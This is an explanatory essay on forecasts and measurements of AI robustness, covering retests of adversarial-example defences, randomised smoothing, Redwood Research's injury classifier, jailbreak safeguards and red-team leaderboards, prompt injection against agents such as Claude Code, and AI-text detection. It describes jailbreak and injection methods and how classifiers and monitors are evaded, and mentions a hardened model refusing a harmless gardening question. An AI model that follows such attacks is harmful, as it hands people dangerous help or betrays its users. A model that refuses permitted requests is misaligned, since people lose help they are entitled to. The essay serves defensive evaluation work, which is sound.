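*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) retested defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's private training data. Some recent defences had looked like exceptions to a known trade-off between privacy and robustness, but attacks adapted to them recovered substantially more data. A formula fitted to other defences then predicted the leakage fairly well, with a pseudo-R² of 0.74, where 1 is a perfect fit. If that result holds up, researchers could estimate how well a new privacy defence will withstand adapted attacks before anyone runs them.

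*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) retests published jailbreak defences with attacks aimed at each one, but describes this as a harder test than the original papers used, not a correction of them. This matters for scoring because a paper that claims only that its defence stops existing attacks makes a narrower forecast, which a stronger attack does not refute.

### The share of claims that failed

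The table counts a claim as failed if robustness on retest was substantially lower than the original paper claimed. It excludes the two 2026 papers.

| Retest | How the retesters chose | Example before the retest | The same example after | Claims that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | First seven papers on detection | 98.5% of altered digits detected | None detected | 10 of 10 |
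| *Obfuscated Gradients*, 2018 | All that qualified at one conference | 80% robust accuracy | 30% | 7 of 9 |
| *On Adaptive Attacks*, 2020 | Conference papers, one per idea | 50% robust accuracy | 0.16% | 13 of 13 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Well-known and varied | 2% of attacks succeed | 96% succeed | 12 of 12 |
| All four | | | | 42 of 44 |

The overall share is 95%. Nearly all these papers overestimated their defence, often by most of the robustness they had claimed.

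### Why 95% is not a base rate

These retests don't justify giving the next published defence a 95% chance of failing, because the failure rate depends on which defences the retesters included. Easy targets aren't the main problem, since the 2017 and 2018 retests covered almost every defence of the kind they examined, and 17 of those 19 claims still failed. But in 2018 Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from one conference and left out three others, two because they came with proofs and one because it claimed only to resist attackers without access to the model. If all three would have held, the failure rate for that conference drops from 78% (7 of 9) to 58% (7 of 12). The nine also included a detection method that its designers said they had not intended as a defence.

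The 44 defences are a small and prominent part of the field. Several years ago, Croce and colleagues put the number of papers on adversarial examples at over 3,000. Leading conferences favour striking results, and a defence tends to look more striking if its designers tested it badly. The four retests also aren't independent of each other, because Nicholas Carlini is an author of all of them. Someone good at breaking defences may also be good at telling which areas are worth attacking.

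This kind of count understates how well the surviving defences have held up. Researchers commonly test new attacks on two well-known adversarially trained models, which Croce and colleagues describe as having withstood many thorough evaluations. Adversarial training still counts as a single success in the table, however many attacks have since failed to break it.

A less selective retest found more moderate results. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which RobustBench later adopted, and ran it on 49 models from recent conference papers, not counting defences that add randomness. Robust accuracy was below the published figure for 48 of the 49, but the typical drop was only about 4 points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The failure rate is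 therefore 98% if any shortfall counts, but 27% if only drops of more than 10 points count. Defences that add randomness did worse, losing more than 10 points in seven of nine tests.

Many of these failures were mild. For example, an adversarially trained model that had kept 47% accuracy under attack in 2018 dropped to 44% under AutoAttack. Its designers' claim was slightly too high, but relying on it would not have misled anyone by much.

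The 27% is probably too low, though. Several designers never replied to Croce and Hein or could not supply a model, and their defences may have been weaker than average. AutoAttack also isn't tailored to individual defences. It left one defence with 18.5% robust accuracy, while the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for the same technique left 0.16%. For image classifiers of that period, the share of seriously overstated claims was probably between a quarter and nine tenths, and even a quarter is a poor record for peer-reviewed results.

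The 2018 and 2020 retests assumed that attackers had full access to the model, as the original papers did. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests nine defences to find out whether those that fail under this assumption might still work against weaker attackers, who can't see inside the model. A company that keeps its model private may care more about this question than about how defences fare against attackers with full access.

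Retesting a defence with a stronger, adaptive attack would also miss some errors in the original papers. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measures how many refusals are due to a guardrail, a protective layer around a language model. With the same attack, prompts and judge, the guardrail had a statistically significant benefit in three of four comparisons or in none, depending only on which text the researchers let it read during the test.

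### Claims that rest on a proof

Some researchers responded to these failures by combining several weak defences, hoping that one would catch attacks that another missed. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that the combinations it tested were not much harder to beat than their separate parts, and Nasr and colleagues likewise got past several language-model filters used together. Certified defences have a better record, because they come with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated threat model can succeed.

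The best-known method is randomised smoothing. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, has an ordinary classifier label them all, and returns the most common label. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) gives the definition, which in slightly simplified form is

*g*(*x*) = the class *c* for which the probability that *f*(*x* + *ε*) = *c* is largest

where *f* is the ordinary classifier, *g* the smoothed one, and *ε* random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. A small change to the image makes little difference to the whole cloud of noisy copies, so it can shift only a limited share of the votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how much change the vote can absorb. If the winning label has a probability of at least *p*, and *p* is above one half, the answer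 stays the same for any change smaller than

*R* = *σ* × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

Here Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, which run from 0 to 1. If *σ* is 0.5 and the winning label has a probability of 84%, then Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is about 1 and *R* is about 0.5.

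The theorem covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, so only an error in the proof or the code could make the guarantee fail. But the program has to estimate *p* from a sample of noisy copies, so each certificate holds with a chosen high probability rather than with certainty.

Guaranteed robustness comes with lower accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of images against changes smaller than 0.5. The ordinary ImageNet classifier in the 2018 retest got 78% of unaltered images right. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 49% is a minimum that holds under any permitted attack, and the ordinary classifier has no such guarantee.

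The guarantee also covers only very small changes. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of size 0.5 moves each colour value by about a third of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. RobustBench's ImageNet test lets the attacker move every value by four steps, about twelve times as far. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says that the changes randomised smoothing covers are typically smaller than changes people fail to notice, and that the method needs a lot of extra computation. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) says that the standard version protects equally in every direction around an image, which has led researchers to look for versions that certify regions of other shapes. It also mentions a series of negative results about the method.

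A certificate can also be too pessimistic, because it gives a lower limit on robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper limit. The most resistant handwritten-digit classifier that Croce and Hein tested had a proven minimum of 93.32%, obtained by a method other than smoothing. That minimum held when AutoAttack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 93.96%, which leaves the true figure within a range of 0.64 points. The designers had also reported 96.38% from their own attacks, which was at least 2.4 points too high.

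Forecasters should treat certified claims separately from the 42 failures in 44. They can be nearly certain that a correct proof will survive later attacks. They still have to predict whether anyone will accept the loss of accuracy, and whether real attackers will stay within the small changes the proof covers.

### Redwood Research's attempt at near-perfect reliability

Adversarial training held up better than most defences in the retests, but it still left more than half of the altered CIFAR-10 images misclassified. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried it on a problem that demanded far greater reliability. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe the goal as avoiding even a single catastrophic failure once a system is in use. They used injuries to fictional characters as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language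 model continued a story by one sentence, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character got hurt.

The team hired contractors to find sentences about injuries that the classifier let through. Over three rounds, it retrained the classifier on these examples, machine-made paraphrases of them, and further examples that contractors wrote with a software tool. The average time contractors took to find a failure then roughly doubled, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The remaining failures were also less blatant, with more injuries implied rather than described directly.

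After adversarial training, contractors could still find a failure in under half an hour. On ordinary story text, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious passages both before and after the training. With so few misses, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test could not have detected even a fairly large gain. The classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, though human raters found the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones.

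The project fell well short of its goal, and Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that failures remained. They called the work exploratory and hoped that later research would make adversarial training reliable enough for high-stakes uses. They also published how long paid attackers needed to find a failure. A later team can try to beat that time, which makes the result easier to check than a bare statement that the classifier is robust.

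## Jailbreaks and prompt injection: predictions of a fix and measured resistance

Redwood Research judged its classifier by how long paid attackers took to find a failure, and testers now judge commercial chatbots in much the same way. They pose as people who want detailed help with something the developer has trained the model to refuse, mostly hacking or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In 2024 one prominent researcher expected jailbreaks to be solved within months, while others had already argued that there might never be a solution.

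### The layers of defence

Nearly every chatbot has refusal training, in which the developer gives the model many harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. Some developers also train the model to reason about their rules before it answers. Such training changes how the model usually responds but doesn't remove its dangerous knowledge, and a request unlike those in the training data may still bring that knowledge out.

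In 2024, Andy Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers, which act on a model's internal representations (the patterns of numbers that encode what it is reading and writing). Training pushes the representations of harmful text away from the original model's, so that a harmful answer becomes incoherent as the model writes it. It also keeps the representations of harmless text as they were. The developer doesn't have to anticipate each attack, because the model must represent harmful content to write it, however the attacker phrases the request.

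Classifiers are separate programs that read the user's request, the model's answer or both, and block what looks harmful. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one such system. Anthropic writes principles about what is allowed, for example recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Its model Claude then generates example requests and answers, in several languages and in the style of known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them.

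Some developers add monitors that read the model's reasoning before the user sees an answer. Adam Gleave, co-founder of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, would choose this defence if he could have only one. He said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that testers can usually jailbreak a model but struggle to keep the harmful plan out of its written reasoning.

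A company that runs a model on its own computers can combine all these layers. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone who downloads them can switch off the classifiers and cheaply undo the refusal training.

### The forecast that 2024 would bring a solution

In June 2024, davidad predicted that jailbreaks would be solved by the end of that year. According to the Manifold market *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle*, the circuit breakers paper made him willing to say so publicly. By his definition, as paraphrased in the market, jailbreaks would be "solved" if a company could offer a dangerous model to customers online and be reasonably certain that they couldn't access its dangerous abilities. This doesn't require proof that no jailbreak exists, but it requires more than making jailbreaks harder.

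Some evidence supported optimism. In September 2024 Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of the circuit-breaker paper, posted that three models protected by circuit breakers and related methods were still unbroken in a jailbreaking contest with about 500 registrants. One commenter on the market wrote that making language models robust looked much easier than doing the same for image classifiers. Another thought that defences against single-message attacks looked promising, but that attacks spread over several messages still had to be dealt with by the end of the year.

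Others in the discussion were less convinced. Someone linked to a tool that automates attacks spread over several messages. One of the contest's hardened models refused to explain how to grow roses. One participant noted that people in AI safety usually reject a defence that leaves even one working jailbreak, because a single success against a very capable model could be catastrophic. The same person didn't much like this threat model, but thought it accounted for most of the reasons to care about jailbreaks.

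A "yes" required three expert endorsements. The market's creator decided which experts counted, and promised to publish a full explanation if their own endorsement was one of the three. In mid-December, traders gave "yes" a 4% chance. That was an easy forecast with two weeks left, but later evidence supports it. A year later, government testers were still finding universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

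### Forecasts that there would be no fix

Zou, the lead author of the 2024 paper behind davidad's optimism, was also the lead author, with different colleagues, of a well-known 2023 paper that gave reason for pessimism. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* showed that a computer could generate jailbreaks automatically and that some of them also worked on commercial chatbots. Zou's group doubted that developers could ever fully patch the weakness, because a decade of work on similar attacks against image classifiers had not produced a fix.

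The same year, Wolf and colleagues proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, within a simplified mathematical framework, if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can bring it out, and longer prompts can do so more reliably. Roughly, the reasoning treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved writer and a badly behaved one. Suppose the odds start at a million to one in favour of the well-behaved writer, and the badly behaved writer would be four times as likely to produce each sentence of the prompt. After ten such sentences the odds are about even, because 4<sup>10</sup> is roughly a million. By this argument, training that makes bad behaviour rarer only makes the necessary prompt longer. The theorem doesn't cover how hard that prompt is to find, or systems in which a separate classifier blocks the answer.

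In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society), a 45% chance that it would be solved only afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. FAR.AI counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if attacks could still do limited or temporary harm.

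The essay mainly argues that greater ability had not made systems robust. FAR.AI's researchers had trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go-playing system far stronger than any human, in 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computation that went into KataGo. They had expected Go systems to be unusually hard to exploit, because the purpose of the game is to withstand an opponent. The essay also argues that no machine-learning system doing a non-trivial task had ever withstood a well-resourced attack.

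These numbers imply a 65% chance of an eventual solution, which is less pessimistic than the essay's argument. Nobody can score them until transformative AI arrives. The essay's one nearer prediction, that a solution within the next decade seemed unlikely to anyone who expects transformative AI soon, stays open until 2033.

### How Anthropic's classifiers performed

Anthropic tested an early version of its classifiers by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to use a single technique to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions they were given. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But this version refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so it wasn't fit for release.

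Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, and increased the computation required by 23.7%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

Anthropic let the public attack this version for a week in February 2025, in a test with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them passed all eight levels, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another had a borderline case.

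The demo's result is compatible with the earlier test. If something has not happened in *n* independent tries, statisticians can use the rule of three to be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. If each hour counts as a try, no success in 3,000 hours is consistent with any rate up to about one per 1,000 hours, and the demo's rate was lower, at one per 3,700 hours. The comparison is rough because the versions and questions differed and hours of attack aren't independent.

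The demo was also easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic didn't patch the classifiers during the week. Anthropic's implied forecast holds up well. When it opened the demo, it warned that the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak and predicted only that finding one would take far more effort.

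In early 2026 Anthropic described a successor that needs less computation. A small probe checks Claude's internal activity during every conversation, which takes almost no extra computation because the model has already produced that activity. If the probe finds something suspicious, a stronger classifier examines the request and the answer together. The older system judged them separately, so it could miss an answer that looked harmless without the question. The new system adds about 1% to the computation required and refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of real use.

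Testers spent 1,700 hours on the new system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. The lack of a universal jailbreak is weak evidence of improvement, because if attackers still succeeded once every 3,700 hours, as in the demo, there would be a 63% chance of seeing no success in 1,700 hours. Anthropic's better evidence is that the rate of serious weaknesses per attempt was the lowest of any method it had evaluated.

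### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacks new models for their developers and records how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of this work. The institute had broken every system it tested, and the jailbreaks produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The time needed varied greatly, as the table shows. The table also includes figures from *State of Jailbreaks*, a 2025 talk by Davies, who works on these tests at the institute, and a later result from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

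| System | Type of request | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Another leading model, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One model, its best-defended subject | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harms | About 10 minutes |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours |

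The first two rows show a fortyfold increase in attack time over six months. Davies said he would have been very happy to hear of such a change in advance, so even a specialist had expected less progress. Part of the difference comes from luck and prior knowledge, because the ten-minute attack was already public and the seven-hour one was new. The increase also comes from only one comparison in one subject. For recent models from different companies, he put the time at 30 minutes to five hours.

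The institute attributes the gains mainly to money and effort rather than to smarter models. Davies recalled that when he entered the field, some people expected jailbreaks to stop working once models were intelligent enough to see what the user was doing. In a contest the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's score on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. More capable models did slightly better, but the difference was far less than fortyfold.

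Hours are a crude measure, as Davies acknowledged. They depend on the attacker, and the institute expects a novice would take far longer. They also fall when attackers get better tools. Davies predicted that attacks would grow more sophisticated, and in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers.

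### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

Companies test their safeguards in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues ran the same 1,500 attacks for FAR.AI on the flagship models of four companies (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They built the attacks from 67 mostly public techniques. A computer combined the techniques at random for 1,000 of the attacks, and an experienced attacker chose the combinations for the other 500.

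Every attack was first tested on 8 harmful requests per subject. The subjects were chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and hacking. Only attacks that worked on at least half the requests in a subject went on to a second round of 24, and those that passed that round were tested on the full set of 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one subject.

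| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks worked on Grok 4.5, compared with about 6% of the random ones. Newer models were not always safer. Grok 4.5 no longer had the weakness on biological requests that the expert found in Grok 4.3, but random search found more universal jailbreaks in it overall. Random search found no universal jailbreaks for biological requests in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The host of The Cognitive Revolution found this odd, because it suggests that both companies knew how to protect one subject but had not yet protected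 others. Gleave replied that this was partly because the whole industry had started with biology and safeguards take about a year to prepare.

The figures of $58 and $278 are the money spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. That calculation fails when the number is zero, so Timm and colleagues estimated a floor with the rule of three. Suppose that a share *p* of all the attacks the toolkit can build are universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 random attacks include none is

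(1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>

This probability drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/1000, so the testers can be 95% confident that no more than three attacks in a thousand would work. Someone drawing attacks at random would have to try at least 333 on average to find one that works, and the cost of trying that many is the floor on the expected cost of finding one.

The floor depends on how many attacks the testers ran. If they had run 2,000 without success, the floor would have doubled, though the model would have been no safer. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same $14,200 floor on biological requests, where random search also found no successful attack. The floor is on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less, and it covers only random combinations from this toolkit.

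*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary for the public, reports that the cost of breaking the models varies more than a hundredfold, which is probably more than the data can support. An attacker can save money by trying each attack on a few requests and fully testing only the promising ones. This shortcut sharply lowers Timm and colleagues' estimates for the two weaker models, but the lower bound for the other two is $14,200 with or without it. If the attacker tests every attack in full, the median cost across the five subjects is $925 for Grok 4.5 and $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the stronger models cost at least 15 times as much to break as Grok and four times as much as Gemini. The models rank in the same order with or without the shortcut.

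The tests left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes the prompt in response to the model's answers. They covered only conversations, not agents that carry out tasks, and only models that companies host themselves. The automatic grader missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers recognised, so the counts are probably too low. The testers also did not check whether the answers were correct, which could matter because Anthropic found that some jailbreaks cut Claude's score on a hard science test from 74% to as little as 32%. However, Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this drop disappears as models become more capable.

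Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told WIRED that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, since some jailbreaks are more serious than others. That is a reasonable objection to the counts, but it doesn't explain why the same test found no jailbreaks in two competitors' models.

More importantly, other testers did break the stronger models, so a result of zero does not mean "secure". FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, but the UK AI Security Institute developed one in six hours. According to Penligent, a security company that summarised OpenAI's safety documentation, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing on GPT-5.6 up to its launch. It developed some within hours, though it had more access than an ordinary customer. OpenAI may have fixed some of these weaknesses before FAR.AI's tests. The more general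 explanation for the different results is that FAR.AI used a fixed set of attacks, while the institute's experts adapted theirs.

### Newer models and downloadable ones

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has figures for models released in November 2026. They give the chance that one attempt gets harmful help:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
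| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Attackers can try repeatedly, so their overall chance of success is higher than these rates. If attempts were independent, 50 of them at 1.4% each would give about an even chance of at least one success. A single success also achieves much less than a universal jailbreak, so the table can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's. In Gray Swan's public contest that month, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the hardest of 24 models to break to 11.4% for the easiest.

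Auditors at the US Government Accountability Office also got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in four covert tests, according to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026). The chatbots first refused to help but later gave information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. Four tests are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that an attacker may not need a universal jailbreak.

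Models that anyone can download have made much less progress. Gleave said that FAR.AI tests every leading one and has never needed more than a few hours to break it. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) reported that low-skill attacks on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. One of these attacks was a public jailbreak for the previous version that still worked unchanged. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that another Chinese model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and up to 99.4% when attacked.

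The small Manifold market on downloadable models gave a 22% chance that a leading one would reliably resist attack by January 2026. FAR.AI's results imply that none did, which would give the forecast a Brier score of about 0.05. Traders' 83% for January 2030 now looks high. Such a model would need a defence that still works after the attacker has full control of the model, and the UK AI Security Institute reports only limited progress on that problem, even in exploratory research.

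### Prompt injection

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking because the user is usually the victim rather than the attacker. The risk grows as people let AI agents read their messages, run programs and spend money.

Prompt injection is hard to fix because a language model receives everything as one sequence of text, including the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of any web page it reads. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers largely fixed it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. Developers can mark the different parts of a language model's input and train the model to give some parts priority, but this only makes the model less likely to obey hidden instructions, because nothing in its design prevents it from doing so.

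The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022 and soon wrote that he didn't know how to solve it. He was especially sceptical of using more AI to detect the attacks, since nobody could be sure that such a detector would always work. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre came to a similar view. It warned that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they had SQL injection, an earlier kind of attack on databases, and advised them to limit the damage it can do. The same month OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and said that it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. OpenAI sells agents that are exposed to the problem, so it had little reason to exaggerate.

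None of these warnings rules out lower attack success rates, and developers have reported very low ones. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its model GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions but 97.13% of those hidden in other material, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The hidden attempts therefore succeeded 2.87% of the time, almost 300 times as often as the direct ones. An agent that met 24 independent hidden attempts with that success rate would have about an even chance of obeying at least one.

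Tests with fixed attacks can also be badly misleading, as they were for the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues retested in 2025. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a recent example involving Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which has a mode that replaces permission requests with an automatic safety check. An outside firm hired by Anthropic tested the mode with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each, and no attack succeeded. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for this mode, and it worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small number of trials.

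By the rule of three, 720 failures in a row put the success rate below 0.4%. But the test ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and if only the scenarios count as independent, the limit rises to about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones tested. Rehberger's attack was a new kind, so the firm's result couldn't predict whether it would succeed.

Other evidence from late 2026 is more limited. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider in simulated office work. PromptArmor sells security services, so it benefits from alarming results, but its finding agrees with Rehberger's.

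### Two meanings of "solved"

If solving jailbreaks means eliminating them all, the pessimists have been right so far. The newest models still give harmful help in a few per cent of attempts, and davidad's forecast is already almost two years too early. The pessimists' position is also easy to defend, because a single working jailbreak is enough to confirm it, and failed attacks can't prove that no jailbreak exists.

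If a fix means making jailbreaks slow and difficult, optimists have a better case, at least for the best-protected commercial models. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests on biological misuse, the time experts needed to jailbreak a model rose from minutes to hours. Gleave estimated in 2026 that jailbreaking the strongest models would take a determined expert weeks. He had spent a decade working on adversarial robustness, mostly convinced that nobody would solve it, but he now believes that defenders have the advantage in stopping chatbots from giving detailed help with harmful requests. His organisation's 2023 essay put the chance of a solution before transformative AI at only 20%. He hasn't published a revised figure, and the essay's question covers far more than chatbots, so his change of mind doesn't show that the 20% was too low.

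Gleave's explanation supports the commenter who thought language models would be easier to protect than image classifiers. An attacker can defeat an image classifier with an invisible alteration that changes one label. To get useful help from a chatbot, the attacker must keep it cooperating through thousands of words without any monitor noticing. The image researchers' experience was therefore a good guide to whether jailbreaks would persist, but a poor guide to how much effort a jailbreak would take.

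Even judged by the cost of an attack, davidad's date was too early. In December 2024 Anthropic's classifiers were not yet protecting a product, and a year later the institute could still break some leading models in half an hour. The low cost of breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026 also shows how much a forecast about "AI models" depends on which models the forecaster had in mind, and an attacker can choose the weakest one.

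Gleave's reasoning doesn't apply to prompt injection, where an attack may need only a single action, such as forwarding an email. That action can look normal to a monitor that has no information about what the user wanted. Willison's warning has held up for four years under the strict standard. The evidence on whether attacks have become harder is mixed, since routine attacks now fail much more often, but one skilled researcher could still get past a defence that had scored perfectly.

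## Detecting AI-written text: early confidence, impossibility arguments and later results

Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection have to withstand deliberate attacks. Detecting AI-written text is often easier, because someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer may do nothing to disguise it. In 2019 researchers reported detection rates above 90% but doubted that these rates would last. In 2023 others argued that detection would become nearly impossible. By 2026 the best detectors caught nearly all undisguised AI text and hardly ever flagged human writing.

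### How detectors work without a watermark

If the developer has not hidden a watermark in the text, a detector has only the wording to go on. Some detectors measure how predictable the wording is. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and chatbots mostly choose words with high probabilities. The detector runs a passage through a language model and calculates its perplexity:

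perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) × the sum of log *p*(word | earlier words) over all *n* words )

A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, each word was as hard for the model to predict as a choice among ten equally likely words. Low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the passage. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the commercial detector GPTZero also measures how much predictability varies within a text.

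DetectGPT, a method from 2023, rewords a passage slightly, many times over, and compares the probabilities:

score = log *p*(*x*) − the average of log *p*(*x*′)

Here *x* is the passage and *x*′ a reworded version. Text from a language model tends to sit near a local peak of that model's probabilities, so almost any rewording makes it less probable and the score is high. Rewording a human passage has a less consistent effect.

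Other detectors are classifiers. A developer collects many human and machine texts and trains a model to tell them apart. The model can use vocabulary, punctuation and structure as well as predictability, but it may fail on text unlike its training examples. Pangram, another commercial detector, is a classifier whose developers repeatedly search for human texts that it wrongly flags and train it on those.

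### Detection claims from 2019

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages during 2019 because it feared misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of several detectors on equal numbers of human and GPT-2 texts, so guessing would have scored 50%. A simple classifier based on the frequency of words and word pairs scored 88% against the smallest version of GPT-2 but only 74% against the largest. A classifier built on RoBERTa, a language model suited to analysing text, scored about 95% against the largest version, though it needed texts of roughly 70 words to get above 90%.

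Solaiman and colleagues expected detection to get harder as models grew, because larger models' text was already harder to detect. They reasoned that if a model ever reproduced the full distribution of human writing, no detector that relied only on content would be good enough. They also predicted that people would find AI text increasingly hard to recognise. When OpenAI released the full model, it called detection a long-term challenge and judged 95% accuracy too low for a detector to be used on its own.

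*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, and then turned it into a detector. Grover distinguished its own articles from real ones with 92% accuracy, while the best existing detectors reached 73%. Accuracy depended heavily on the relative sizes of the detector and the generator. The smallest Grover detector scored 71% against the largest generator, and the largest detector scored 99.8% against the smallest generator.

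The 92% accuracy also depended on training the detector on 5,000 articles from the generator it was trying to detect. When it had at most a few hundred of these, and the rest came from a smaller version of Grover, accuracy was about 78%.

Zellers and colleagues attributed the success to a dilemma in how models choose words. A model that can choose any word occasionally picks an odd one, and its text drifts further from human writing as it gets longer. Developers therefore often restrict the choice to the most likely words, such as those that together hold 96% of the probability. But people use unlikely words too. If each word in a human text has a 4% chance of falling outside the permitted set, only about 1.7% of 100-word passages will contain no such word (0.96<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.017), so a long passage without any is suspicious. Grover was good at spotting its own articles because it could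 best identify which words the generator had excluded.

"Defending Against Neural Fake News" (2019) concluded that publishing generators was essential, since people would have little defence against a generator that its owner kept private. This turned out to be wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their leading models' weights private, but other companies still detect text from those models well. They need only samples of a model's output, which anyone can buy.

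### OpenAI's withdrawn classifier

Two months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) introduced a free detector meant to work on text from many developers' models. On a deliberately difficult set of English texts, it caught 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. OpenAI described the tool as very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, warned that people could edit AI text to evade it, and said it was unclear whether detection would have an advantage in the long term. OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023, less than six months after the launch, because of its low accuracy.

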